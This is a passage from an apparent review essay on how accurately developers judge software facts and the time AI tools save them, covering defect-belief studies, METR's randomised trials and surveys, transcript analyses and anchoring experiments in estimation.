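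| Files with more commits | 46% | 0.51 |
| Files with more removed lines | 35% | 0.43 |
| Files whose main contributors wrote less of them | 30% | 0.63 |

Two beliefs, about large commits and weak ownership (the last row), had strong support. The researchers measured weak ownership by the share of a file's contributors who had each made less than 5 percent of the changes. The belief about weak ownership was the least popular of the ten, while the most popular, about complex histories, had only weak support. Across all ten, the rank correlation between popularity and support is about −0.2, so the more popular beliefs were not better supported. However, eight of the medians lie between 0.43 and 0.51, so their exact order means little.

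The result for large commits is probably inflated. The researchers measured how many defects followed a commit by adding up the later bug fixes to all the files it touched. If every file later needs one fix, a commit that touches 20 files scores 20 and a commit that touches one file scores 1. Commits that touch more files usually change more lines, so larger commits would tend to score higher even if they caused no extra defects.

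The choice of method also affected the other strong result. In their 2019 test, Shrikanth and Menzies did not find enough support for the belief about weak ownership. Their strongest correlation was between a file's number of commits and its number of bug fixes, but part of that correlation was built in because every bug fix is itself a commit. The later study avoids this problem by counting commits before a release and bug fixes after it.

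Shrikanth and Menzies think that beliefs and evidence differ largely because the evidence comes and goes. Only 24 percent of the projects showed at least minimum support for all ten beliefs, and in those projects the support appeared in only 10 to 36 percent of releases. As projects aged, the correlation for weak ownership fell in 51 percent of them and rose in just 2 percent. A developer could therefore have learned something true from an early release and kept believing it after it stopped being true. That is plausible, but nobody asked the developers of these 37 projects what they believed or when they started believing it.

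Some of the variation between releases may also come from the analysis. The researchers kept only correlations that were significant at the 1 percent level. A rank correlation has to reach nearly 0.8 to pass that test with 10 files, but only about 0.26 with 100 files. The researchers report that the beliefs had stronger support in small releases, those with fewer than 18 files, but only 18 percent of small releases passed the test. Leaving out the rest would make support look stronger in small releases even if it wasn't.

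### Do older rules about programming hold up?

In *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Engineering*, Shrikanth, Nichols and colleagues (2021) tested five long-standing beliefs about software from a 2003 textbook, using records from an international training course. Between 1995 and 2006, 1,356 developers each wrote the same ten small programs and logged their time and defects. Unlike most project data, these records make it possible to compare many people doing identical work.

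| Belief | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity and reliability depend on a program's length, whatever the language | C and C# programs of similar length | C# developers worked faster and made fewer errors |
| Object-oriented languages reduce errors | Defects in five languages | Fewer than in C for C# and Visual Basic, but not for Java or C++ |
| Quality entails productivity | Defects made in design and coding, and defects removed in testing | Median correlation of 0.6 |
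| Individual performance varies considerably | Coding speed and coding defects | No correlation |
| It takes 5,000 hours to turn a novice into an expert | Developers with at least three years' experience, and the rest | No overall difference in speed or defects |

The researchers consider only "quality entails productivity" supported. But their test shows that programs with more early defects also had more defects to remove in testing, which is unsurprising and doesn't measure productivity directly. Their verdict on individual performance has a similar problem, since whether fast developers make more errors is a different question from whether some developers are much faster than others.

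The result for experience is the most relevant to the Microsoft survey, where the claim that more experienced programmers produce fewer defects scored 3.86. Experienced developers on the course made about as many errors as novices, although among users of Java and C++ they worked faster. But most people could finish these exercises of 100 to 200 lines in an afternoon, and experience may matter far more in a codebase with millions of lines. Developers also used the language they were most comfortable with, so the differences between languages may reflect who chose C# rather than C# itself.

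### Can developers tell how many defects are left?

Developers seem to judge defects better when they have just examined the code in question. El Emam, Laitenberger and Harbich (1999), in *The Application of Subjective Estimates of Effectiveness to Controlling Software Inspections*, asked 30 engineers at Bosch Telecom to look for defects in one of three modules, each between 375 and 666 lines long. The modules came from working systems, and a colleague who knew the code had planted typical defects in them. Each engineer worked alone with a checklist and then estimated what percentage of the defects they had found. This gives an estimate of the total:

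estimated total = defects found / estimated share found

An engineer who finds 6 defects and believes these are 75 percent of the total is estimating that there are 8. If there are actually 10, the relative error of that estimate is −20 percent.

The median relative error was zero, and the middle half of the errors ran from −25 to +21 percent. Loosely speaking, the engineers were well calibrated as a group, and most were individually not far off. One engineer, who usually worked on a different platform, gave an estimate that was much too high and had found a far larger share of the defects than he or she thought. Experience with the programming language or the type of application had no significant relation to accuracy, but a sample of 30 could easily be too small to detect a modest one.

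These errors are larger as a percentage of the defects still in the code. Suppose an engineer finds 5 of 10 defects and underestimates the total by 25 percent. The estimated total is 7.5, which leaves 2.5 defects instead of 5, an error of −50 percent. The percentage doubles because the engineer already knew about the 5 defects found and could only be wrong about the rest.

The engineers' estimates were still useful for deciding whether to reinspect a module. They led to better decisions than the usual practice of never reinspecting when the required quality was high, and made almost no difference when it was low. However, never reinspecting is a weak baseline when the required quality is high, and El Emam and colleagues did not compare the engineers' estimates with statistical methods for estimating the remaining defects.

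A 1985 study by Selby, which they cite, compared reading code with two ways of testing it and asked people what share of the faults they had found. The estimates correlated with the true shares at 0.79 among code readers and 0.57 across all three techniques. A correlation can't show whether the estimates were too high or too low overall, but the Bosch study suggests little such bias, at least for small modules.

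Both results depend on knowing how many defects there were. At Bosch, the total used included the planted defects and any others the engineers reported, but not defects that everyone missed. If the modules contained many of those, the engineers' estimates were too low. Planted defects may also be easier to find than natural ones, although the researchers tried to prevent this by reusing defects that developers had previously found in the code.

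## Can developers tell how much AI speeds up work on their own projects?

The engineers at Bosch estimated the total number of defects just after seeing the ones they had found. But developers who estimate how much time an AI tool saved them never see how long the task would have taken without it, so checking their estimates requires a randomised trial like the one METR ran in early 2025.

### The 2025 trial

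For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 developers from large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their repository for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. The repositories averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for each task. If so, they could choose any tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI chat and agent, with the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with it forbidden, and the tasks took two hours on average.

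The target quantity was

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

so −50 percent would mean that AI halved the time. To estimate it, the researchers used a regression on the logarithms of the times, which allowed for how hard the developers had expected each task to be. They also asked the developers after the trial how much AI had changed their times, and asked outside experts to predict the result.

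| Source of the figure | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecast | −39% |
| 54 machine learning experts, forecast | −38% |
| The developers, forecast | −24% |
| The developers, estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% (interval +2% to +39%) |

If a task would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers' forecast implies 76 minutes with it, and the measured effect implies 119. Tasks done with AI therefore took about 57 percent longer than the forecast saving implied (119 / 76 ≈ 1.57).

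The estimate afterwards is more surprising than the forecast, because the developers had recorded the time for every task themselves and so had evidence of the slowdown. But no task appeared twice in their records, and each developer had on average only eight or nine tasks with AI and seven without, ranging from minutes to hours of work. A 19 percent difference would be very hard to notice in so few tasks of such different sizes.

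The developers were much better at telling long tasks from short ones than at predicting how AI would affect their work. Their forecasts of task times had a correlation with the actual times of 0.64 when AI was allowed and 0.59 when it was forbidden, so they knew a fair amount about the work itself.

The experts had a detailed description of the study and could earn $50, or in some cases $100, for an accurate forecast. They had not done the tasks, so their error can't have come from working with AI on them. They may have relied on earlier experiments, which had found gains of 21 and 56 percent on artificial programming tasks.

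### Why did AI slow these developers down?

In the current version of the paper, Becker and colleagues examine 21 possible explanations. They find some evidence for five, evidence against six, and mixed or no evidence for the other ten.

Two of the five explanations for the slowdown concern the AI tools' limitations. The developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. They also said that the AI didn't use unwritten knowledge about the project. Two more explanations are that the repositories were large and complex, and that the developers already knew them well. The slowdown was greater on tasks they were more familiar with. The fifth is that the developers were over-optimistic about AI, which may have led them to keep using it when it slowed them down.

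In screen recordings of 74 tasks, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information when AI was allowed. They spent a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output, and they were idle somewhat more often. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took 9 percent of their time, and waiting took 4 percent.

The recordings also suggest one reason developers may have felt faster than they were. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and easier work may well seem to take less time. The researchers could not establish whether developers were accepting slower work because it was easier. They warn against reading much into any single explanation, because the trial was too small to test each one separately.

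### How well does the result hold up?

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) re-analyzes the trial's data, which came from only sixteen developers, and calculates the interval with a method designed for small samples. It estimates a slowdown of 18.8 percent, with an interval from −0.2 to +41.6 percent. This interval just includes zero, whereas the original just excluded it, so we can't be certain that AI slowed these developers down.

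The evidence that the developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed is stronger than the evidence that it slowed them down. They forecast a time saving of 24 percent and later reported one of 20 percent, but even at the favourable end of either interval, AI saved essentially no time.

The size of the slowdown also depends on the calculation. The raw average time was 34 percent longer with AI, partly because random assignment happened to put slightly harder tasks in that group. According to *Counting the Bandages*, the data equally support saying that AI increased developers' hours by 24 percent. All of these figures point to a slowdown, but readers comparing the developers' estimates with a single headline number should know that there are others.

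None of them describes every task. The re-analysis estimates that AI could have helped on anywhere from 2.6 to 82.1 percent of the tasks. The range is wide because nobody did the same task both with and without AI. A developer who remembers AI saving an hour on a particular bug may be right about that bug.

Critics could also object that the developers were still learning to use the tools. Nearly all had used tools such as ChatGPT before, but only 44 percent had used Cursor. Becker and colleagues reply that developers with Cursor experience slowed down by a similar amount, and that they saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. Their reply is reasonable but not conclusive, because it relies on small groups within an already small sample, and good habits may take more than 50 hours to form. Even if inexperience explains the slowdown, it doesn't explain why the developers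 thought AI had sped them up.

Some developers said they had used AI more than usual because they were in an experiment, but those who reported normal use had a similar slowdown. The researchers say their data are consistent with large time savings on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

### Do people always overestimate the time AI saves?

In an earlier trial, programmers instead underestimated how much AI sped up their work. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), they wrote a simple web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible, some of them with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as they type. Lobentanzer (2026), in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*, reports that the group with Copilot finished 56 percent faster but estimated its gain at only about 35 percent.

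A web server is a standard exercise that the programmers could write from scratch, so the task suited Copilot far better than a bug in a ten-year-old codebase would. The programmers seem to have noticed that Copilot helped, but not how much. In one trial, people estimated a 20 percent gain and the measured result was a 19 percent slowdown. In the other, they estimated a 35 percent gain and the measured gain was 56 percent. This suggests that people's estimates vary less than the real effects do, but two trials with different people and different questions are not enough to establish it.

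Lobentanzer also describes a study of 252 physicians who used AI to write up their consultations. Of these, 86.5 percent thought they were spending less time on documentation, but the saving each physician perceived had no overall association with the measured change. Heavier use of the tool was associated with somewhat less documentation time, so the physicians may have been right as a group that it helped.

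The largest recent comparison of expected and actual time savings from AI studied the general public. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,691 people on simple tasks, such as adding two numbers or naming an Olympic medallist. In the second, one group predicted how long the tasks would take, and another did them with or without an AI chatbot.

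| | Predicted (seconds) | Measured (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 99.0 | 93.7 |
| With AI | 43.3 | 86.2 |
| Time saved by AI | 55.7 | 7.5 |

Participants accurately predicted how long the tasks would take without AI. Nearly all of their error was in predicting the time with AI, which was twice as long as they expected. The measured saving of 7.5 seconds could have been due to chance, and on the easier versions of the tasks, AI made people about 10 seconds slower. Writing the prompt took 49 seconds on average, longer than reading and using the answer. Participants may have forgotten to include this time in their predictions.

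Using AI didn't correct the illusion. In the third experiment, Yu and colleagues randomly assigned participants to do two tasks with or without AI, then let them choose whether to use it for the next tasks. Those who had started with AI chose it 44.5 percent of the time, compared with 27.7 percent for those who had started without it, and were more inclined to think that it was faster.

These results fit METR's trial, in which weeks of use hardly changed the developers' minds. But adding two numbers has little in common with fixing a bug. Also, different people made the predictions and did the tasks, so the experiment can show only a bias in the group as a whole.

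### Why METR could not simply repeat the trial

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools and more developers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe it in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. The 57 developers, ten of whom had returned from the first trial, contributed more than 800 tasks from 143 repositories.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
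|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The second trial points toward a speed-up, though both of its intervals include zero. METR considers the figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, a problem that a larger sample would not fix. Some declined to take part because the coin toss would forbid AI for half of their tasks. Of those who did take part, between 30 and 50 percent said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20.

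Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. AI would save 5 minutes on each of six tasks and 60 minutes on each of the other four, a total of 270 minutes out of 1,000, or 27 percent. If the developer keeps those four tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is 5 percent. Randomisation can't correct this because it applies only to the six tasks in the trial.

The figures from the second trial are therefore probably too low. METR thinks the problem affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but that minority may include the people who benefit most from AI. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also made people less willing to work without AI.

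The study also had smaller problems. One developer completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Others ran an agent on one task while working on another, and found it hard to say how much time each had taken. Some also said the quality of their finished work differed between the two conditions. If so, comparing times alone would miss part of AI's effect.

The developers in the first trial used models from early 2025, so the 2025 slowdown does not describe current tools. By February 2026, METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year before. Models have improved a great deal since. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants one of two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match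 what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

That pilot avoids the refusals by giving everyone an AI model and the same task, but this means it can't measure how much time either model saves compared with working without AI. The developers most convinced that AI helps them have become the hardest to test. The large error found in 2025 may have shrunk or even changed direction since.

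### Speed and value

METR also ran its 2026 survey, partly because trials have become so difficult. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Only 87 of the 349 respondents were software engineers, and the others included researchers, academics, students, founders and managers.

The gap can be large even if people use AI for only a few hours a week. METR gives the example of someone who spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If AI makes no difference to the other 36 hours, the week's work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours without AI, or 3.9 times as long.

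But nobody would have spent 120 hours on the website. Without AI, this person would have done 40 hours of ordinary work. If the website is worth the same as 6 hours of that work, the week with AI is worth 42 hours instead of 40, a gain of 5 percent.

In *Task Substitution and Uplift*, published in May 2026, METR separates three quantities: the speedup on tasks people would have done without AI, the speedup on the tasks they do with it, and the increase in the value of their work. In the website example, AI doesn't speed up the original tasks, but it speeds up the new ones by a factor of 3.9 and raises the value of the work by a factor of 1.05. Someone who reports working about four times faster is therefore right about the new tasks, but a manager would be wrong to expect four times as much useful work.

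The median survey respondent put the gain in value from AI at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. The March 2025 figure can be compared with the trial's results on speed, because the trial's participants did not seem to change their choice of tasks because of AI, which kept speed and value closer together. They forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, which means working about 1.3 times as fast (1 / 0.76). They actually took 19 percent longer, which means working about 0.84 times as fast (1 / 1.19). The gain that people recalled in 2026 therefore matches what developers believed in early 2025, not what the trial measured. However, the survey covered different people, and many of them may have done work for which AI was already useful.

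METR checked whether respondents' answers agreed with each other and found that the measures of value were moderately correlated. The median respondent said they would give up 29 percent of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, which seems broadly in line with a large gain. METR calls the salary evidence weak, because a language model had estimated the salaries and some people offered more than their whole pay. More importantly, such checks can catch careless answers but not sincere mistakes. The developers in the 2025 trial, for example, gave consistent answers before and after it.

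The researchers looked more closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. They could see public results in two cases, and in both they were confident that the person had overstated the gain. In two other cases, the way people described using AI made them suspicious, and in a fifth they believed that agents were doing an impressive amount of work. They had too little information about the remaining two.

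METR's own employees may have reported smaller gains than other groups because they knew about the 2025 trial and corrected their answers toward the truth, or they may have overcorrected. Their work may also suit AI less well, or give them fewer chances to switch to tasks that AI does well. METR leans weakly toward the first explanation but can't distinguish between them using the survey.

AI companies survey their own staff in this way to judge how much AI is speeding up AI research, which affects how soon more dangerous systems might arrive. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own findings on how hard it is to get calibrated answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration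 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence instead, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check employees' impressions against it.

### Estimating the saving from transcripts

Coding agents keep transcripts of their sessions, and these offer a way to estimate time savings without forbidding anyone to use AI. A researcher at METR analysed 5,305 transcripts that seven of its technical staff had produced with Claude Code in January 2026. For each person and day, the researcher calculated

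time savings factor = estimated time without AI / estimated time with AI

A language model read a summary of each session and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful parts of the work. The researcher measured the time spent with AI by counting the ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message. Each window counted once, even if the person typed to several agents during it.

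The factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13 for the seven people. METR treats them as a soft upper limit on the real productivity gain, partly because people use AI for work they wouldn't otherwise have done, as in the website example. In a sample of eight pull requests from one staff member, the equivalent of three and a half were work of this kind, and they accounted for about 47 percent of the estimated time without AI.

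The factor also covers only work done with the agent. A researcher who codes for four hours at four times the usual speed and spends four hours in meetings does 16 + 4 = 20 hours' worth of work in eight hours, an overall speedup of 2.5 times.

The person with the highest factor ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one at a time. Running several agents at once may be a real advantage that a trial would miss if it assigned developers one task at a time. The extra agents may also have done less valuable work.

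Several staff members also estimated, for a few days, how many times faster Claude Code had made them, and all of their estimates were lower than the figures from the transcripts. This is the opposite of the 2025 trial, where developers thought AI helped more than it did, but it doesn't show that the staff underestimated the gain. When the researcher compared 34 of the language model's time estimates with human ones, the model's were usually longer, and the two typically differed by a factor of two or three. The human estimates were also guesses about how long the work would have taken without AI, which is the same judgement that the method was supposed to replace.

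The ten-minute windows also add some error. Half an hour spent reading an agent's code without typing to it may not count as time with AI at all, while a one-word message counts as ten minutes. The transcripts are precise enough to distinguish a gain of 1.5 times from one of 10 times, but not to check a developer's claim of being "twice as fast".

### Surveys of hours saved

Many surveys ask developers how many hours a week AI saves them, and the answers vary widely. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites a 2025 JetBrains survey in which nearly nine in ten developers reported saving at least one hour a week, and one in five at least eight. About 60 percent of the engineers surveyed for *Beyond the Commit* (2026) said that GitHub Copilot saved them less than an hour. JetBrains asked about AI tools in general rather than one product, which may explain part of the difference.

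Satisfaction with a tool is a poor guide to how much time it saves. *Beyond the Commit* found that 86 percent of engineers were satisfied with Copilot, but the correlation between satisfaction and reported time savings was only 0.34. Nearly 400 engineers were very satisfied even though they saved only about half an hour a week.

Developers' estimates of the time AI saves them can also change faster than the savings plausibly could. According to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026), the share of developers in Atlassian's annual survey who reported saving at least ten hours a week dropped from 68 to 26 percent in one year. The tools improved over that year, so they probably did not start saving people much less time. Different people may have answered, or developers may have come to take AI for granted and begun comparing it with last year's tools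 instead of with no tools.

*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI-assisted programming, finds that the largest gains are those reported by users and vendors and the smallest are those measured independently, with about 70 percentage points between the extremes. Much of that gap comes from comparing different tools, tasks and years, so it doesn't measure how far developers misjudge their own time savings.

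Developers may judge the parts of their work better than the whole. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), 82 percent of respondents said they spent less time writing code than before. On average, respondents reported spending less time on five of six activities, all except code review.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used 300 million work events from 718 firms to compare firms that adopted AI tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but the amount of software produced did not rise as much. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. A developer at one of these firms could be right about writing code much faster and still overestimate how much sooner the project will be finished, because the extra code has to wait for a colleague's review.

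## Why might past experience anchor a developer's answer?

The developers in METR's first trial forecast that AI would save them 24 percent of their time, and after a measured slowdown they still estimated that it had saved them 20 percent. One possible reason is that they started from their forecast and adjusted it only slightly. Psychologists call such a starting value an anchor, and the tendency of estimates to stay too close to it anchoring.

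### The classic experiments

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, demonstrated anchoring with irrelevant numbers. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100, then asked them whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25 percent in the group that saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45 percent in the group that saw it stop at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

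People can also create their own anchor by starting a calculation they don't finish. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8, and their median answer was 512. The other group saw the same numbers in descending order, and their median was 2,250. The correct answer is 40,320. Someone who multiplies the first four numbers before time runs out has reached 24 in the ascending order and 1,680 in the descending order, and has to guess the rest from there.

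People make a similar mistake with plans that have many steps. If a release depends on seven independent tasks, and each has a 90 percent chance of being on time, the chance that all seven are on time is 0.9⁷, or about 48 percent. In an experiment that Tversky and Kahneman describe, most people preferred to bet that seven 90 percent events would all happen rather than bet on a single 50 percent event, although the first bet was less likely to win. They explain this by saying that people start from 90 percent and don't lower their estimate enough.

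### Why do people stop too close to the anchor?

The psychologists Epley and Gilovich thought that how an anchor affects an estimate depends on where the anchor comes from. Someone guessing the freezing point of vodka may start from 0°C, the freezing point of water, and adjust downward because they know that is too high. In *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic* (2001), participants who described their reasoning mentioned adjustment only when they had produced the anchor themselves. *Are adjustments insufficient?* (2004) compared such estimates with the true answers and found that people tended to adjust too little. According to *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (2006), they stop at the first value that seems plausible. Someone who starts from 0°C and thinks vodka could freeze anywhere between −10 and −40°C will answer about −10°C.

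Another explanation is selective recall, which doesn't involve adjustment. Chapman and Johnson suggest that an anchor makes people think of the ways the thing they are judging fits it. A developer who hears that a project might take 20 months may think of what could be difficult, while one who hears "two months" may think of the parts that already exist. In Chapman and Johnson's experiments, anchoring weakened when participants had to consider how the thing they were judging differed from the anchor.

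Simmons and colleagues (2010) found that people do adjust away from anchors that others supply. The adjustment is hard to detect when people are unsure which way to adjust, since some go up and others go down. The researchers concluded that the difference between the two kinds of anchor is not fundamental and that adjustment and selective recall are complementary.

Stopping early may also be a sensible way to save effort, as Lieder and colleagues argued in 2018. Imagine that a developer's first guess is 64 lines off and each round of thinking halves the error, so the first four rounds remove 32, 16, 8 and 4 lines of error. If a round is worth the effort only when it removes more than 6 lines, the developer should stop after three rounds, with an error of 8 lines. If each round takes twice as much effort, the developer should stop after two, with an error of 16. On this account, anchoring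 is the error that remains when more thinking isn't worth the effort. Higher pay for accuracy should then reduce anchoring, but it did not in the wheel of fortune experiment.

If either the adjustment account or the effort account is right, people in a hurry should stay closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested this in four studies with 898 people and found no such effect. In one study, participants estimated the lengths of rivers, and a time limit cut their median time from 266 to 124 seconds without making anchoring significantly stronger. However, the people with the time limit didn't report feeling more hurried than the others, so it may have put them under little pressure. Lieder and colleagues did find that people relied more on anchors when taking longer was penalized, but Röseler and colleagues doubt that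 the unusual task in that work measured anchoring in the normal sense. They also consider the main version of the selective recall account falsified. Psychologists are therefore much more certain that supplied numbers affect estimates than they are about why.

### How a memory could become the anchor

Tversky and Kahneman point out that readers never learn how average word length varies from line to line, because nobody pays attention to it. Few developers pay attention to their average commit size either, so they have to construct an answer when a survey includes the question.

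A developer estimating the size of a typical commit might first remember a painful 300-line rewrite from last month. That is clearly too large, so the developer adjusts downward and stops at 40 lines, the top of the 5-to-40-line range that seems plausible. A colleague who finds the same range plausible but first remembers correcting a typo will adjust upward and stop at 5. Their estimates differ by a factor of eight, even though they know the codebase equally well.

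Developers can make much the same errors without any anchor. Tversky and Kahneman call judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind "availability". In one experiment, people heard a list of names and judged whether it contained more men or more women. They wrongly chose whichever sex had the more famous names. A developer who remembers ten commits, mostly large ones, and averages them correctly will still overestimate commit size because the sample is biased. Survivorship can bias the sample before memory does, because developers spend most of their time on software that has lasted.

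Experience that was once accurate can also go out of date. A programmer who still relies on the 1974 habit of judging speed by counting instructions is making a different mistake from remembering a biased sample or adjusting too little.

The remedy depends on which of these has happened. A developer who remembers mainly large commits would benefit from seeing a random sample, and one whose knowledge is out of date would benefit from this year's figures. A developer who is anchoring may already have all the right information but need a different starting point.

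### Experiments with software estimates

In the best-known software experiment on anchoring, Jorge Aranda gave 23 people a ten-page description of a system for analysing foreign trade and asked how many months it would take to deliver (*Anchoring and Adjustment in Software Estimation*, 2005). Most were graduate students in computer science, and about a fifth worked in the software industry. They could use any method and usually spent one to two hours on the task.

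The documents differed only in a quotation from a manager at the client. In one version, the manager admitted having no experience with software projects but guessed that this one would take 2 months. In another, the manager made the same admission but guessed 20 months. In the third, the manager offered no guess. The estimates averaged 6.8 months after the low guess, 17.4 after the high guess and 8.3 without one.

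Erik Løhre, a psychologist at Simula Research Laboratory in Norway, ran larger experiments with 381 professional developers for his doctorate. He and his supervisor, Magne Jørgensen, later published *Numerical anchors and their strong effects on software development effort estimates* (2016). Science Norway's *This makes us miss the mark in completion time* describes two of the doctoral experiments. For a searchable library system, developers estimated about 60 hours with no anchor, and 30 if Løhre had first asked whether it would take less than 10. For a web application with maps, they estimated 40 hours with no anchor, and 160 if they were first asked how likely it was to take less than 1,000. Nearly all of them thought 1,000 hours would be enough, so they recognised that the number was high, but it still influenced their estimates.

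Log ratios make these results comparable:

share of the way to the anchor = log(estimate with anchor / estimate without) / log(anchor / estimate without)

The share is 0 if people ignore the anchor and 1 if they simply repeat it.

| Experiment | Anchor | Without anchor | With anchor | Share of the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aranda, trade system | 2 months | 8.3 months | 6.8 months | 14% |
| Aranda, trade system | 20 months | 8.3 months | 17.4 months | 84% |
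| Løhre, library system | 10 hours | 60 hours | 30 hours | 39% |
| Løhre, map application | 1,000 hours | 40 hours | 160 hours | 43% |

In Løhre's experiments, the low and high anchors had similar effects on this scale, each moving estimates about 40 percent of the way to the anchor. In Aranda's, the two effects were very different, but only six people made estimates without seeing a guess, and the low anchor's effect was not statistically significant. He suggests that estimators may be optimistic by default, in which case a low anchor would lower their estimates only a little.

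Some of a client's influence on estimates may be reasonable. A client who expects a project to take 20 months may want a more thorough product than one who expects it to take 2, and an estimator could be right to allow for that, whereas a spin of the wheel gives no information about the right answer. The software experiments therefore show that a client's number strongly affects estimates, but not that the whole effect is a mistake.

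The effect also seems weaker when the estimates are a company's real work. Jørgensen and Grimstad paid 46 outsourcing companies to estimate the same five projects, an experiment covered in Aranda's review *The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimates* (2011). Some companies received altered specifications. One alteration was a note on how little effort the old system had taken, which resembles the past experience a developer might remember. The alterations affected the estimates much less than similar changes had in the laboratory.

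Anchors affect opinions about code, not just forecasts. *The Mind Is a Powerful Place* (2020) reports an experiment in which participants saw pieces of code with an invented score for how easy each was to understand. Everyone saw the same code, but the scores marked it as easy for one group and hard for the other. The scores had a large effect on how understandable participants rated the code, but no apparent effect on how quickly or correctly they answered questions about it.

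In all of these experiments, someone else supplied the anchor. Jørgensen comes closer to past experience in *Relative Estimation of Software Development Effort*, where developers estimate one task by comparing it with another. He found that comparing can bias their view of how similar the tasks are and make their estimates too optimistic, and that the choice of comparison task matters. But he chose the comparison tasks himself, whereas developers in ordinary work pick them from memory.

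### Did experience or a warning help?

Experience made no visible difference in Aranda's study. Thirteen of the 23 participants had estimated real projects before, and their estimates averaged 7.8 months with a low guess, 9.0 with no guess and 17.8 with a high guess. The gap between the low and high conditions was 10 months for these people and 10.6 months for the whole group. Thirteen people split among three conditions are too few to detect a modest benefit from experience, but Løhre's participants were all professionals, and anchors still affected their estimates considerably.

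The manager's admission of inexperience was a kind of warning, but it did not cancel the guess's effect. Letting participants state a margin of error did not help either. They gave an average margin of 26 percent either way, yet the longest times considered possible after the low guess averaged 8.7 months, while the shortest times considered possible after the high guess averaged 12.8 months.

Training helped more. *An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers* (2018) reports experiments in which 410 developers saw a low or a high productivity figure and then estimated the productivity of their own project. Some had previously attended a workshop on biases in judgement. The effect of the anchors, measured by Cohen's *d* (the difference between the two groups' average estimates divided by the typical spread within a group), was 1.19 without the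 workshop and 0.72 with it. If the estimates followed a bell curve, a random developer who had seen the high figure would give a higher estimate than one who had seen the low figure about 80 percent of the time without the workshop and about 70 percent with it, compared with 50 percent if the anchors had no effect. The workshop mainly reduced the effect of the high figure.

A brief warning seems to have much less effect, at least on anchors that people generate themselves, such as a remembered project. Epley and Gilovich reported in 2005 that a warning made 48 participants adjust further from such anchors, but Norris (2019) repeated the experiment with three samples of about 200 people each and found no consistent benefit. FORRT's page *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, which tracks attempts to repeat the 2006 paper, lists one failure and one mixed result. In the mixed one, anchoring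 appeared reliably, but a warning did not change its strength.

### Are remembered task times too short?

When developers forecast working time, the past figure they start from may also be wrong. Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie argued in 2005 that people underestimate how long tasks will take because they remember earlier tasks as shorter than they were. If a developer remembers a ten-hour repair as seven hours and predicts seven hours for a similar one, the error comes from the remembered figure rather than from how the developer adjusted it.

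Two experiments in *Bias in memory predicts bias in estimation of future task duration* (Roy and Christenfeld, 2007) support this. People underestimated past and future durations in similar ways, and conditions that changed the remembered time, such as familiarity with the task, changed the predicted time in the same direction. When the task was new to them, the underestimation disappeared. In *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration* (2008), Roy and Christenfeld found that people overestimated tasks of less than two minutes and underestimated longer ones, both from memory and in advance. No task in that study lasted more than about 15 minutes, so the results may not apply to programming tasks that take days.

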